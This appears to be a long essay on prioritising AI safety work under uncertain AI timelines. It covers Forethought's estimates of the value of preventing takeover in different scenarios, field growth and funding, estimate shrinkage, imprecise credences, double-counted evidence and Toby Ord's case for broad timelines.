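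A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. With the paper's central figures, the product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. An initial improvement leads to another 0.56 times as large, which leads to another 0.56 times as large as that, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. If the figures stayed constant and companies kept adding resources, algorithms would eventually improve at least 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast therefore doesn't prove that the loop could sustain itself.

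The loop could also weaken as it runs. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step comes to need almost no compute, the total only halves. Progress speeds up briefly, then stalls until AI learns to improve the other step. Shortages of data or of compute for experiments could have the same effect. AI might also become very good at tasks whose results a program can check, including much of AI research, but improve more slowly at the rest of the economy's work. A planner who cares about transformative AI would then see the acceleration she was watching for and still have years to wait.

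### What a mechanism adds to a trend

A forecaster with a causal model can say which assumptions would have to fail for the trend to stop, while someone who extends METR's line can say only that it has held so far. The supply of AI chips might stop doubling every seven months, or the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them. People can look for signs of either. Cunningham and his colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish to help, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI assistance. Nobody outside the companies knows how much goes to AI assistance.

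These models also leave their builders a lot of freedom. A modeller can use the same METR measurements to get a date before 2029 by choosing accelerating growth, a one-year horizon and Anthropic's survey, or a date in the mid-2030s by choosing steady growth, an older doubling time and a longer horizon. So a published date is weak evidence for anyone who doesn't know how the modeller chose the assumptions, and most of its value comes from seeing how it changes under different ones.

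Predictions made in advance are harder to adjust. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought benchmark trends would probably slow within a year or two. He also said that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would shorten his timelines, while a doubling would lengthen them. The horizon kept rising quickly over the following months, and he moved his date earlier, whereas a slowdown would have been evidence for a later date.

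Even a forecast that someone accepts in full must be adjusted before it can settle a wager. Brendan Halstead, who wrote the August update with Kokotajlo and Lifland, puts the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%. Since that update, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If there is a 30% chance that regulation or local opposition to data centres delays the milestone beyond 2030, the probability falls to 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, barely above the 40% break-even point. Transformative AI would require further progress beyond an automated coder. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in less than three years.

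## Evidence about where action does more good

A forecast or model can provide the probabilities for the wager on timelines, but not the payoffs, which the earlier examples made up. Evidence about the real payoffs is much scarcer than evidence about AI progress, because nobody can yet observe whether a year of safety research changed the outcome.

Forethought's January 2026 note gives rough estimates for its 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios, leaving aside how probable each one is. In the 2027 scenario, the world is much like today's, and one of today's leading American companies is very likely the first to fully automate AI research. In the 2035 scenario, AI has had a decade to spread through the economy, and China has a substantial chance of leading. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the people who now work on AI safety have had 20 more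 years to learn and raise money.

### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

Forethought separates two ways of affecting the long-term future. One is to make it less likely that AI systems seize control. The other is to make the future better if they don't, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The value of each depends on how well the other goes:

**Value of preventing a takeover = reduction in risk × value of a future without a takeover**

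**Value of improving the future = improvement × probability of avoiding a takeover**

The value of averting an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be afterwards. It would be worth less if a dictator then ruled the world permanently. Arguments about leverage often consider only the reduction in risk, but someone choosing a date to prepare for also has to consider how good the future after each date would be if AI did not take over.

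If AI comes later, it will probably improve more slowly once it does its own research, which would give institutions more warning and more time to use AI systems they still control. Scientists and philosophers will also have learned more by then. But a longer wait for superintelligence leaves more time for a war or an engineered pandemic, and authoritarian governments are more likely to control AI that arrives late.

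The note's two authors, who appear in its tables as Mia and Will, each put numbers on these considerations. They treated the value of a future without a takeover as the probability that it would be close to the best possible, and divided this into four probabilities, each of which assumes success in the rows above it. Mia's estimates come first in each cell and Will's second:

| If there is no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
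|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gains extreme power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe happens | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and bargain successfully | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

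Mia's first row combines two opposite trends. She gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead if AI comes in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. She thinks such a lead would put fewer than 20 people in control of the world about half the time. Her chance of a decisive American lead falls from 85% to 55% and then 35%, and the risk of a coup in that case falls from 22% to 10% and then 7%. For 2027, the combined risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%. It drops to about 20% in 2035, as American coups become less likely, and then rises as a Chinese lead becomes more likely.

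Both authors think the 2035 scenario offers the best future. Mia values it 29% more highly than the 2027 scenario, and Will values it 54% more highly. Reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario on Mia's figures, or by 1.54 points on Will's. Mia's values are several times as high as Will's, but this doesn't affect the comparison, which depends only on the ratio between each author's own values for the two dates.

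The ranking is fragile. Most of 2035's lead over 2027 comes from the third and fourth rows, which Mia calls "illegible guesses", and Will says he is particularly unsure about the fourth. If Mia raised her two guesses for 2027 from 57% to 65% and from 50% to 57%, the lead would almost disappear. Her last column also seems to contain a slip, since its four figures multiply to 0.16 instead of 0.14. Forethought admits that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put 2027 first. The authors had expected later dates to lead to better futures until they considered how much more likely those dates would make Chinese dominance.

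### Different answers for different people

Despite these doubts, Forethought tentatively concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately should concentrate on shorter timelines, because they might well reduce the risk of a takeover by 30–50% more if AI comes soon. Suppose such a researcher could reduce the risk three times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. Her work aimed at 2027 would then do 3/1.29 = 2.3 times as much good on Mia's figures, and 1.9 times as much on Will's. If AI were certain to come on one of those two dates, and work aimed at one were useless on the other, the two options would do equal expected good if she put the probability of 2027 at 30% on Mia's figures, or 34% on Will's.

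Forethought advises funders to focus on scenarios in which AI arrives closer to 2035. New organisations need time to grow and researchers need time to train, so donors would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2027. If AI arrives later and improves more slowly, donors might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers, which would be much easier to multiply than human ones.

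For people trying to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided, the note tentatively recommends focusing on dates around 2045. According to the note, a takeover is less likely on long timelines, so improvements are more likely to matter. It is unclear whether they would also be easier to make. People would understand the problems better by then, but AI safety researchers now have close ties to the leading companies and would probably lose influence if governments or Chinese companies led development instead.

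Two people who assign the same probability to short AI timelines can be right to make opposite wagers if one does research and the other gives money, because research and donations may do the most good under different timelines. Pascal's table, by contrast, gives heaven the same value for every believer.

### What the growth of the field shows

The argument that short timelines are neglected depends on how many people work on AI safety, which can be measured. AI safety organisations employed the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, a rise of 40% a year. Technical staff alone grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. These counts leave out many academics and Chinese research groups, and include some people who work on AI safety only part of the time.

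Funding is growing even faster. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose giving adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the bulletin's figures are guesses, some of the money is counted twice, and two funders have no figure for 2025.

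Cotton-Barratt assumed that the value of one more year of work is inversely proportional to the total work done. If the field grows at a steady rate, its total effort grows at the same rate, so the right-hand column below is also the number of times more good a year of research would do if the deadline were 2027 than if it were 2035:

| Growth of the field each year | Total effort by 2035, compared with 2027 |
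|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 times |
| 21% | 4.6 times |
| 30% | 8.2 times |
| 40% | 14.8 times |

The same growth that supports the wager on short timelines also supports the counter-wager. Someone who recruits people instead of doing research adds workers who will recruit others. If those additions grow as fast as the rest of the field, at 30% a year, one extra worker in 2027 becomes 8.2 workers by 2035. Each of them does 1/8.2 as much good as one researcher would have done with a 2027 deadline, so together they do exactly as much good, and the same is true at any rate of growth.

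These effects no longer cancel if the field grows for reasons other than its own recruitment. If most newcomers join because AI is in the news, an extra recruit in 2027 has fewer successors, but the newcomers still make each person's work less important. Research for an early deadline then has the advantage.

The funding figures suggest that future giving depends heavily on outside factors. More than half of the expected giving for 2026 comes from one foundation, and much of the money that may follow depends on the value of AI companies. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, all causes together would receive $37 billion, and 5% of that would match the total on Manifund's list. A donor who expects such sums to arrive anyway has less reason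 to save for 2035. But if AI progress stalled, the companies could lose value and much of the money could vanish, leaving long timelines more neglected than the growth figures imply.

The number of workers may also soon grow faster. AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice the field's staff in 2025. If a quarter of them stayed, the field would grow by about half in a year. Most of the new workers would be junior, though, and Forethought's case for short timelines is strongest for experienced people.

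### The chance of making a difference

Another argument for the wager on short timelines is that a takeover is more likely if AI comes soon. But a high risk alone doesn't justify acting, because the action may do almost nothing to reduce it. In one thought experiment, God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everybody goes to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land the right way if you hand over your wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but the offer is as bad as the one Pascal's mugger made, because giving up your wallet almost certainly won't affect the coin.

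The case for an act depends on the probability that it will avert a catastrophe minus the probability that it will cause one. The second probability reflects the mirror hypothesis that preparing for early AI does harm. If a project has a 3 in 100,000 chance of averting a takeover and a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing one, its net benefit is 1 in 100,000. If the chance of causing one were also 3 in 100,000, the net benefit would be zero, whether the overall risk was 5% or 50%.

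The overall risk can still affect how much a given effort achieves. If each unit of work raises the odds of avoiding a takeover by the same small percentage, the change in probability is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the risk. That change is largest when the risk is 50% and close to zero when either outcome is nearly certain.

If a planner thinks the risk is 50% on short timelines and 10% on long ones, the same work changes the probability 2.8 times as much on short timelines (0.25/0.09). If she thinks the risks are 90% and 50%, it changes the probability 2.8 times as much on long timelines. In both cases she believes early AI is more dangerous by 40 percentage points, but this supports the wager in the first case and the counter-wager in the second, so she also needs to know how high the risks are.

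### Work that stays useful

Leverage also depends on how much value people's work keeps if they prepare for the wrong date. Suppose that each strategy is worth ten units on the timeline it was designed for. Work for short timelines keeps half its value if AI comes late, while work for long timelines keeps only a fifth if AI comes early. The short-timelines strategy is then worth eight units more than the other if AI comes early and five units less if it comes late, so the break-even credence in early AI is 5/13, or about 38%, instead of 50%.

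The commenter under *Broad Timelines* who expects this sort of asymmetry offers no measurements to support that judgement. Another commenter doubts that work for short timelines does so little harm if AI comes late. Forethought partly supports the first view, since researchers who prepare for an early date form a community that can move on to other problems if AI hasn't arrived by then. But it points out that some work for long timelines has to begin now, because a planner can't fit ten years of building institutions into the last two.

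In his March 2026 essay, Toby Ord gives a reason why work aimed at short timelines might lose more of its value than people expect. There were no large language models in 2017, nine years before the essay, and by 2035 the leading companies, the technology and the governments in charge may all be different. Plans that depend on who runs a particular company today could then be useless. General research skills would last better, so how well work transfers depends on the kind of work as much as on its intended date.

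Ord also calculates how much expected value a slow project loses because AI might arrive first. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real effect and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. This loss is small compared with the differences between projects, since someone's best option is often several times as good as their second best. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, though he still favours a mixture.

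He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's future, because he thought AI might be too close, and he now considers it one of the best things he has done. Success stories like this show that slow projects can be very valuable, which seems to support patience. But they are weak evidence about whether there is time for another, because anyone who can look back on a finished project lives in a world where transformative AI did not arrive first.

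### Shrinking a claimed advantage

Suppose someone estimates that her work would do eight times as much good if AI came soon. With the field growing at 30% a year, neglect alone could justify that estimate. If work for one timeline were useless on the other, her break-even credence that AI will come soon would be 1/9, or about 11%, so even many people who expect AI late would have reason to prepare for early AI.

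*Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) explains why she should not use the figure as it stands. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote it in response to people who ranked charities by rough estimates of their value. He compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, even if they had no reason to think the first was biased.

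A beer-rating site that Karnofsky describes handles this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. Under the same rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97, close to the average because it has only three reviews. The older one would score 4.70, because its 200 reviews far outnumber the ten imaginary ones.

For estimates that don't come from counting reviews, Karnofsky uses a prior, which describes what someone would expect before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow bell curves, the best combined figure is an average of the two in which each has a weight of one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

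**Adjusted estimate = (prior/*s*² + estimate/*t*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)**

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the prior and *t* that of the estimate's error. Leverage ratios multiply, so it is easiest to measure them in doublings. A ratio of eight is three doublings, and a ratio of one, at which neither timeline has an advantage, is zero. Suppose the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of one doubling, and the estimate has an error of two doublings. Then:

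(0/1 + 3/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 doublings

The claimed ratio of eight shrinks to about 1.5 (2^0.6), which raises the break-even credence from 11% to 40%. The adjusted figure is uncertain by about 0.9 doublings, so there is roughly a one-in-four chance that her work would do more good if AI came late.

An error of two doublings means that the true ratio could easily be 2 or 32. An error that large is plausible because changing the field's growth rate from 10% to 40% a year moves the ratio from 2.1 to 14.8, nearly three doublings. Doubts about Cotton-Barratt's assumption and about how well the work transfers add further uncertainty.

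The prior matters just as much:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Ratio of 8 shrinks to | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling | 1.1 | 47% |
| One doubling | 1.5 | 40% |
| Two doublings | 2.8 | 26% |

David Barry, a commenter on the post, found the same sensitivity with charities. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it described a charity in the top 5% of its kind. A typical charity of that kind then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

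Ord, who also commented, accepted that people should adjust estimates in this way but objected that bell curves are sometimes the wrong shape. The shape matters most for extreme claims. If a mugger's offer has a claimed value of X and an error as large as X, Karnofsky's formula adjusts its value to X/(X² + 1), so promising more makes the offer worth less. A prior that gives more probability to extreme values would reduce the claim less drastically. A leverage ratio of eight is much less extreme, and the harder question is where to centre the prior.

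Centring the prior on a ratio of one applies the Principle of Indifference again, because it assumes that a person has no more reason, before making the estimate, to expect an advantage on short timelines than on long ones. Someone who already thinks short timelines probably have twice the leverage should centre the prior on a ratio of two, which gives an adjusted ratio of 2.6 and a break-even credence of 28%. GiveWell acknowledges that people can disagree about what to compare an estimate with, and Karnofsky prefers an honest intuition to a formula that leaves out most of what he knows.

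Choosing the highest of several estimates creates another source of error. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option that looks best usually turns out worse than predicted, even if each estimate is unbiased, because its estimate probably erred in its favour. Suppose 2027, 2035 and 2045 were equally good, and each estimate had an independent error of half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. The highest estimate would typically exceed the second by about a third. Forethought's lead of 29% or 54% for 2035 is close to what error alone could produce. Both authors chose 2035, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they shared their arguments.

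The evidence about leverage is therefore closer to symmetric than the evidence about dates. METR's measurements can make one rate of progress more probable than another, but growth in the field supports both wagers, and a higher risk of takeover can favour either. Because there are real reasons on both sides, the situation is closer to Greaves's complex cluelessness than to her reversed stories.

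The balance can be much clearer for one person than for the field. A student who will finish her training in 2031 can do little if the decisive year is 2027, and she knows this without estimating the value of the future. An experienced researcher with a method ready to test at an AI company has an equally concrete reason to prepare for the early date. Estimates based on facts like these have much smaller errors than estimates of how good the world would be in 2045, so they should shrink much less.

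## Weighing evidence that conflicts or overlaps

People are tempted to assign equal credences to rival gods because nothing seems to favour either one. Someone asking whether AI will arrive soon has good reasons on both sides, since METR's time horizons are rising fast but a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050. She has to decide how much weight to give each reason, and to notice when two sources agree only because one relied on the other.

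### Complex cluelessness

Greaves gives three conditions for complex cluelessness about a choice between two acts:

- There is some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first act would tend to be substantially better than those of the second.
- There is also some reason to think the opposite.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it prevents young children's deaths cheaply. But saving children also affects the size of the population, since the survivors may have children of their own, and parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be beneficial, and either effect might be larger than the benefit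 to the children saved.

Greaves argues that the Principle of Indifference does not apply to the debate over population size. Unlike her reversed stories, the arguments that the world is overpopulated have no exact counterparts among the arguments that it is underpopulated. Similarly, METR's measurements and an economist's doubts about how quickly firms will adopt AI are different kinds of evidence about AI timelines, and neither is the reverse of the other.

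It is hard to say exactly where complex cluelessness begins. Greaves admits that her talk of "having some reasons" is "not as precise as one would like". She treats helping an old woman across the road as a simple case, but a determined critic could find reasons on both sides. Passers-by might imitate the kindness, while the drivers who wait burn more fuel. The word "substantially" probably excludes these effects, but Greaves does not say how large an effect has to be to count.

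Ordinary decisions can also meet all three conditions. Greaves mentions choosing a degree course, accepting a job and giving up caffeine, none of which paralyses most people. She suggests that people may be giving too much weight to their unease about charity, or that her conditions may not explain it. For the wager on timelines, the lack of a clear line between these cases matters less than whether someone can weigh the reasons well enough to tell which side of the break-even point they are on.

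### Credences as ranges

One response is to have an imprecise credence, such as 20–60%. In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) compares the probabilities in the range to members of a committee that decides by unanimous vote. If every member prefers one act, the person with that credence should choose it.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, defends a decision rule called maximality, which Greaves also discusses under another name. It rules out an act only if some other available act has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. With the illustrative payoffs used earlier, the short-timelines strategy breaks even at 40%, and each percentage point above that adds 0.1 units to its advantage:

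| Range of credence in short timelines | Advantage of the short-timelines strategy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20–60% | from −2 to +2 units | either strategy is permissible |
| 45–70% | from +0.5 to +3 units | choose the short-timelines strategy |

A wager can need more evidence when credence is a range instead of a single number. Someone whose credence is exactly 40% can act on any evidence that favours short timelines, however weak. Someone with a range of 20–60% has to apply Bayes' rule to every probability in it. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 moves the range to about 22–62%, which doesn't settle the wager because the range still includes 40%. A ratio of 3 settles it by moving the whole range above 40%, to 43–82%. The ratio has to be above 2.7 to bring the lower end past 40%, or under 0.44 to bring the upper end below it.

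*Should you go with your best guess?*, an online essay defending this approach, applies it to a pause in AI development. A pause could give safety researchers time to catch up, or it could let less careful developers take the lead. Suppose someone cannot tell which effect is more likely, then learns that an open letter supporting a pause has 40,000 signatures instead of 34,000. The extra signatures are evidence for a pause, but they need not be enough to decide whether to support one.

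The break-even point may be uncertain too. In the earlier example of shrinking a claimed eightfold advantage, it ranged from 26% to 47%, depending on the prior. If all those values are reasonable, a credence of 45–70% no longer settles which wager is better, because its lower end is below 47%. Moderate uncertainty about each part of a calculation can leave the result very uncertain.

### The case for a single number

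Roger White uses a coin puzzle to argue against credence ranges. His example involves a person who has no idea whether a statement is true, but the puzzle also works for a forecaster whose credence that AI will arrive early is 20–60%. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin, writes the true answer ("early" or "late") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and hides the original markings. The forecaster tosses the coin, and it lands with "early" facing up.

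Her credence in heads was exactly 50% before the toss. She now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if AI will arrive early, so she must have the same credence in both. Let *q* be any probability in her range. The chance of seeing "early" was *q*/2 + (1 − *q*)/2 = 1/2, and the chance of seeing it with the coin on heads was *q*/2. Dividing the second by the first gives

**p(heads, given that "early" is showing) = *q***

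Her credence in heads therefore widens from 50% to a range of 20–60%. If "late" had been showing, it would have widened to 40–80%. She could have predicted before the toss that seeing either side of a fair coin would make her less sure of the odds. Philosophers call this dilation. White thinks it shows that she should not have started with a range.

The philosopher James Joyce accepts dilation and thinks the usual theory of imprecise credences handles the puzzle well. Each probability in the range behaves sensibly. Someone with a credence of exactly 20% in early arrival would put heads at 20% after seeing "early" and 80% after seeing "late", which average 50%. The forecaster's range spreads because she doesn't know which exact credence to adopt. White's argument shows that ranges have odd consequences, but it gives someone with conflicting evidence no way to choose a single number instead.

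Carr objects that ranges are as arbitrary as the numbers they replace. In her example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No particular credence that the next object will be toothpaste seems right, so some philosophers recommend a range. But if the range is 20–80%, it is just as hard to explain why it shouldn't end at 80.001%.

A defender of ranges could avoid sharp edges by giving some probabilities more weight than others. Carr replies that the weights would then represent the person's confidence that the evidence supports each probability, which ordinary credences can already represent. A person can have a single credence in early AI and also be unsure whether it is the right one.

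This uncertainty affects how easily a credence changes. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should still have a credence of one half in heads after seeing three heads. Someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias might also start at one half, but under Laplace's rule of succession, her credence would rise to 80% after the same three tosses. Both credences are equally precise at the start, but the second is much less stable.

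Carr also rejects the idea that unclear evidence requires an unclear credence. Suppose someone promises a friend £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and the friend arrives in trousers that are borderline neon yellow. It may be unclear whether the promise applies, but nobody would conclude that the friend must be paid in some unclear way.

For the forecaster with a range of 20–60%, Carr's approach would give a verdict, though perhaps a fragile one. Suppose she considers only three probabilities:

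| Weight on 20% | Weight on 40% | Weight on 60% | Average | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 38% | long timelines |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 42% | short timelines |

Shifting a tenth of the weight from one end of the range to the other reverses her choice. *Should you go with your best guess?* gives this sensitivity as a reason not to average. If she can't tell how to weigh the evidence, she may be just as unable to weigh the probabilities, and giving them equal weights brings back the problem of multiple partitions. The essay accepts that the ends of a range are somewhat arbitrary but considers a range less arbitrary than a single number.

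In this example, the dispute matters little in practice. At 38% or 42%, the better strategy is ahead by only 0.2 units, so someone who averages and picks the wrong one loses little in expectation. The larger danger is that the correct probability lies outside the range altogether.

Ranges of probabilities can also lead to plainly bad choices. Mogensen discusses two bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. One pays $15 if a statement is false and loses $10 if it is true, while the other has the opposite terms. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But if a person's credence in the statement is 10–80%, each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in that range and a negative one at others. Maximality therefore allows her to refuse the first bet and then the second. Similarly, a funder could reject a project designed for AI arriving early and then one designed for AI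 arriving late, even though funding both was sure to do some good.

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) takes the worry about distant consequences seriously but sees it as a problem of fragile credences, meaning credences that further thought could easily change. *Should you go with your best guess?* quotes his argument from forecasting. People who give precise answers to hard geopolitical questions do better than chance, so Lewis thinks similar reasoning can produce useful guesses about which actions are better.

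The essay replies that declining to give a precise number is not the same as picking one at random, and that success in forecasting geopolitics may not carry over to the far future. AI timelines fall between these two cases, because people can already check year-ahead forecasts of benchmark scores but not forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive.

### How far indecision can spread

If maximality allows either strategy on timelines, it may also allow many other choices. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends an average of about $7,500 on an experience for a critically ill child. In 2013 Make-A-Wish arranged for a boy who had finished leukaemia treatment to spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. GiveWell had estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500.

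Saving a life is surely better than granting a wish, if nothing else differs. But Mogensen thinks the consequences over thousands or millions of years matter far more than either, and that nobody can estimate them even roughly. Studies disagree about whether preventing child deaths raises or lowers population growth. A larger population might damage the environment and might also produce more inventions. Any of these changes could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction.

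If the future is large, even a slight change in extinction risk can outweigh the lives that bed nets save. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If bed nets increase the risk by that much on even one reasonable probability distribution, a charity that grants wishes could have the higher expected value on that distribution. A donor who follows maximality and cares only about doing the most good is then free to choose either charity.

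Mogensen expects the same to be true of GiveWell's other top charities. He also doubts there is good evidence for projects aimed directly at the long-term future, including those on the dangers of AI. He admits he cannot prove that a reasonable person's range must be so wide, and relies on a strong intuition that it should be. He presents the conclusion as a challenge for effective altruists to answer and doesn't claim that no answer exists.

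One answer is to use a stricter decision rule. A very cautious person could choose the act whose lowest expected value, across her range of credences, is highest. If her credence in short timelines is 20–60%, the lowest expected value is 4.4 units for the short-timelines strategy and 5.2 for preparing for late AI, so this rule favours the latter. Mogensen objects that rationality cannot require everyone to act as if the worst estimate were correct.

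*Should you go with your best guess?* keeps maximality and suggests using other moral considerations, such as a duty to stop ongoing atrocities, when maximality gives no verdict. It also points out that maximality still gives clear advice about ordinary goals. For example, using the pavement is safer than wandering blindly in a busy road on every reasonable probability in anyone's range.

The wager on timelines is a narrower problem than Mogensen's because both strategies aim to make the arrival of AI go well. Uncertainty about how valuable a good outcome would be therefore doesn't change the break-even odds, but uncertainty about whether a policy would backfire still can. A planner who includes every distant effect of each strategy might have no more guidance than Mogensen's donor.

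### Counting the same evidence twice

Conflicting evidence can leave people too uncertain to choose, while overlapping evidence can make them too confident. Suppose that three sources favour short timelines, with likelihood ratios of 3, 3 and 2. Multiplying them gives 18, but this is correct only if each source would be just as informative to someone who already knew about the others. The general rule is

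**Combined ratio = ratio of the first source × ratio of the second, given the first × ratio of the third, given the first two**

If the second and third sources only repeat the first, their ratios given the first are both 1, and the combined ratio is 3. A ratio of 18 would raise a 5% credence in short timelines to 49%, above the 40% break-even point, but a ratio of 3 would raise it to only 14%.

Most real sources overlap partly. Suppose METR's chart shows fast progress, which had a 60% chance of happening if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long. A forecaster then predicts early AI. There is a one-in-two chance that she simply follows the chart. Otherwise she uses evidence of her own, which has the same 60% and 20% chances of favouring early AI. Given what the chart shows, the ratio for her prediction is

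(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.3

Together, the chart and the forecast have a ratio of 4 instead of 9.

If the same forecaster predicts late AI, her forecast counts in full. She can't have copied a chart that shows fast progress, so she must have used her own evidence. The ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, the same as if she had never seen the chart. An expert who knows METR's results well and still expects AI in 2050 may therefore be a better source of new information than one who knows them and agrees with them. This only holds if the first expert has other evidence and hasn't just ignored the chart.

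Several sources on timelines overlap in this way. AI Futures Project's original method started from METR's time horizons, and the LEAP panel's organisers asked its members to predict METR's next results. Metaculus forecasters can read all of this before answering.

Missing the overlap can lead to a wrong decision. In the earlier example, METR's trend had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for short timelines, which raised a person's credence from 25% to 35%. Suppose she then reads about a model that predicts early AI because it assumes METR's doubling time, and she applies the ratio again. The two updates have a combined ratio of 2.56 and raise her credence to 46%. She switches to the short-timelines strategy because she has counted the same measurements twice.

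To avoid this, she can ask what each source would have predicted without the evidence she already has. The researchers answered AI Impacts' latest survey in December 2024, before METR published its measure, so they can't have relied on its chart, though they had seen many of the same AI models. AI companies' revenue depends on what customers will pay and would have grown whether or not METR had measured anything. Kokotajlo's estimate based on how much AI speeds up programmers relies less on time horizons than his original method did, although he and his colleagues still chose the estimate's assumptions.

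Overlap also matters when someone averages forecasts. If three forecasters give early AI a 60%, 60% and 5% chance, their mean is 42%. If the two who said 60% both took the figure from the same model, it may be fairer to count them as one, which lowers the mean to 32.5%. Overlap is harder to detect when people change their forecasts to match each other. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* tries to limit the problem by stating figures close to what they believed before deferring to anyone else.

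### Broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that people should spread their credence over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that extremely capable AI would almost certainly arrive by 2030, while Ege Erdil's median estimate for the automation of all remote work was 2045. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to think the experts who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly.

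His other reason is that many of the experts' own forecasts are wide. In the forecast Ord discusses, Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI soon, put the most likely year at 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He thinks a policymaker who understood such a forecast would conclude that the expert has no idea when AI will arrive.

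The spread of published forecast dates is only a rough guide to how uncertain a person should be, because differing definitions can make it too wide and shared sources can make it too narrow.

A wide forecast doesn't settle the wager either, because the result depends on how long the short-timelines strategy would work. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance by 2038. The relevant probability is below the 40% break-even point if the strategy works only for the next five years, and above it if the strategy would still work in 2038.

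Ord warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick a convenient date. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the danger just because experts also think it may stay quiet. Nor can people wait until the date becomes clear, since by then it may be too late to do much. Planning only for the most likely period is also a mistake. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who prepared only for the next term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

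Ord therefore recommends that people working on AI risk hold a portfolio, with some work aimed at early arrival and some at late. He would put somewhat more into short timelines than their probability alone suggests, because the world is least prepared for them. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk favor short timelines even more than that, and are neglecting projects that take five years or more. Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give more to charity, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later.

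Diminishing returns strengthen the case for a portfolio. Suppose, as Cotton-Barratt did, that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the effort, and that work for one timeline is useless on the other. If the same percentage increase in effort does equal good on both, the best share of effort for short timelines is equal to their probability. If it does twice as much good on short timelines, the best share is larger:

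| Credence in short timelines | Best share if both timelines have equal leverage | Best share if short timelines have twice the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% |

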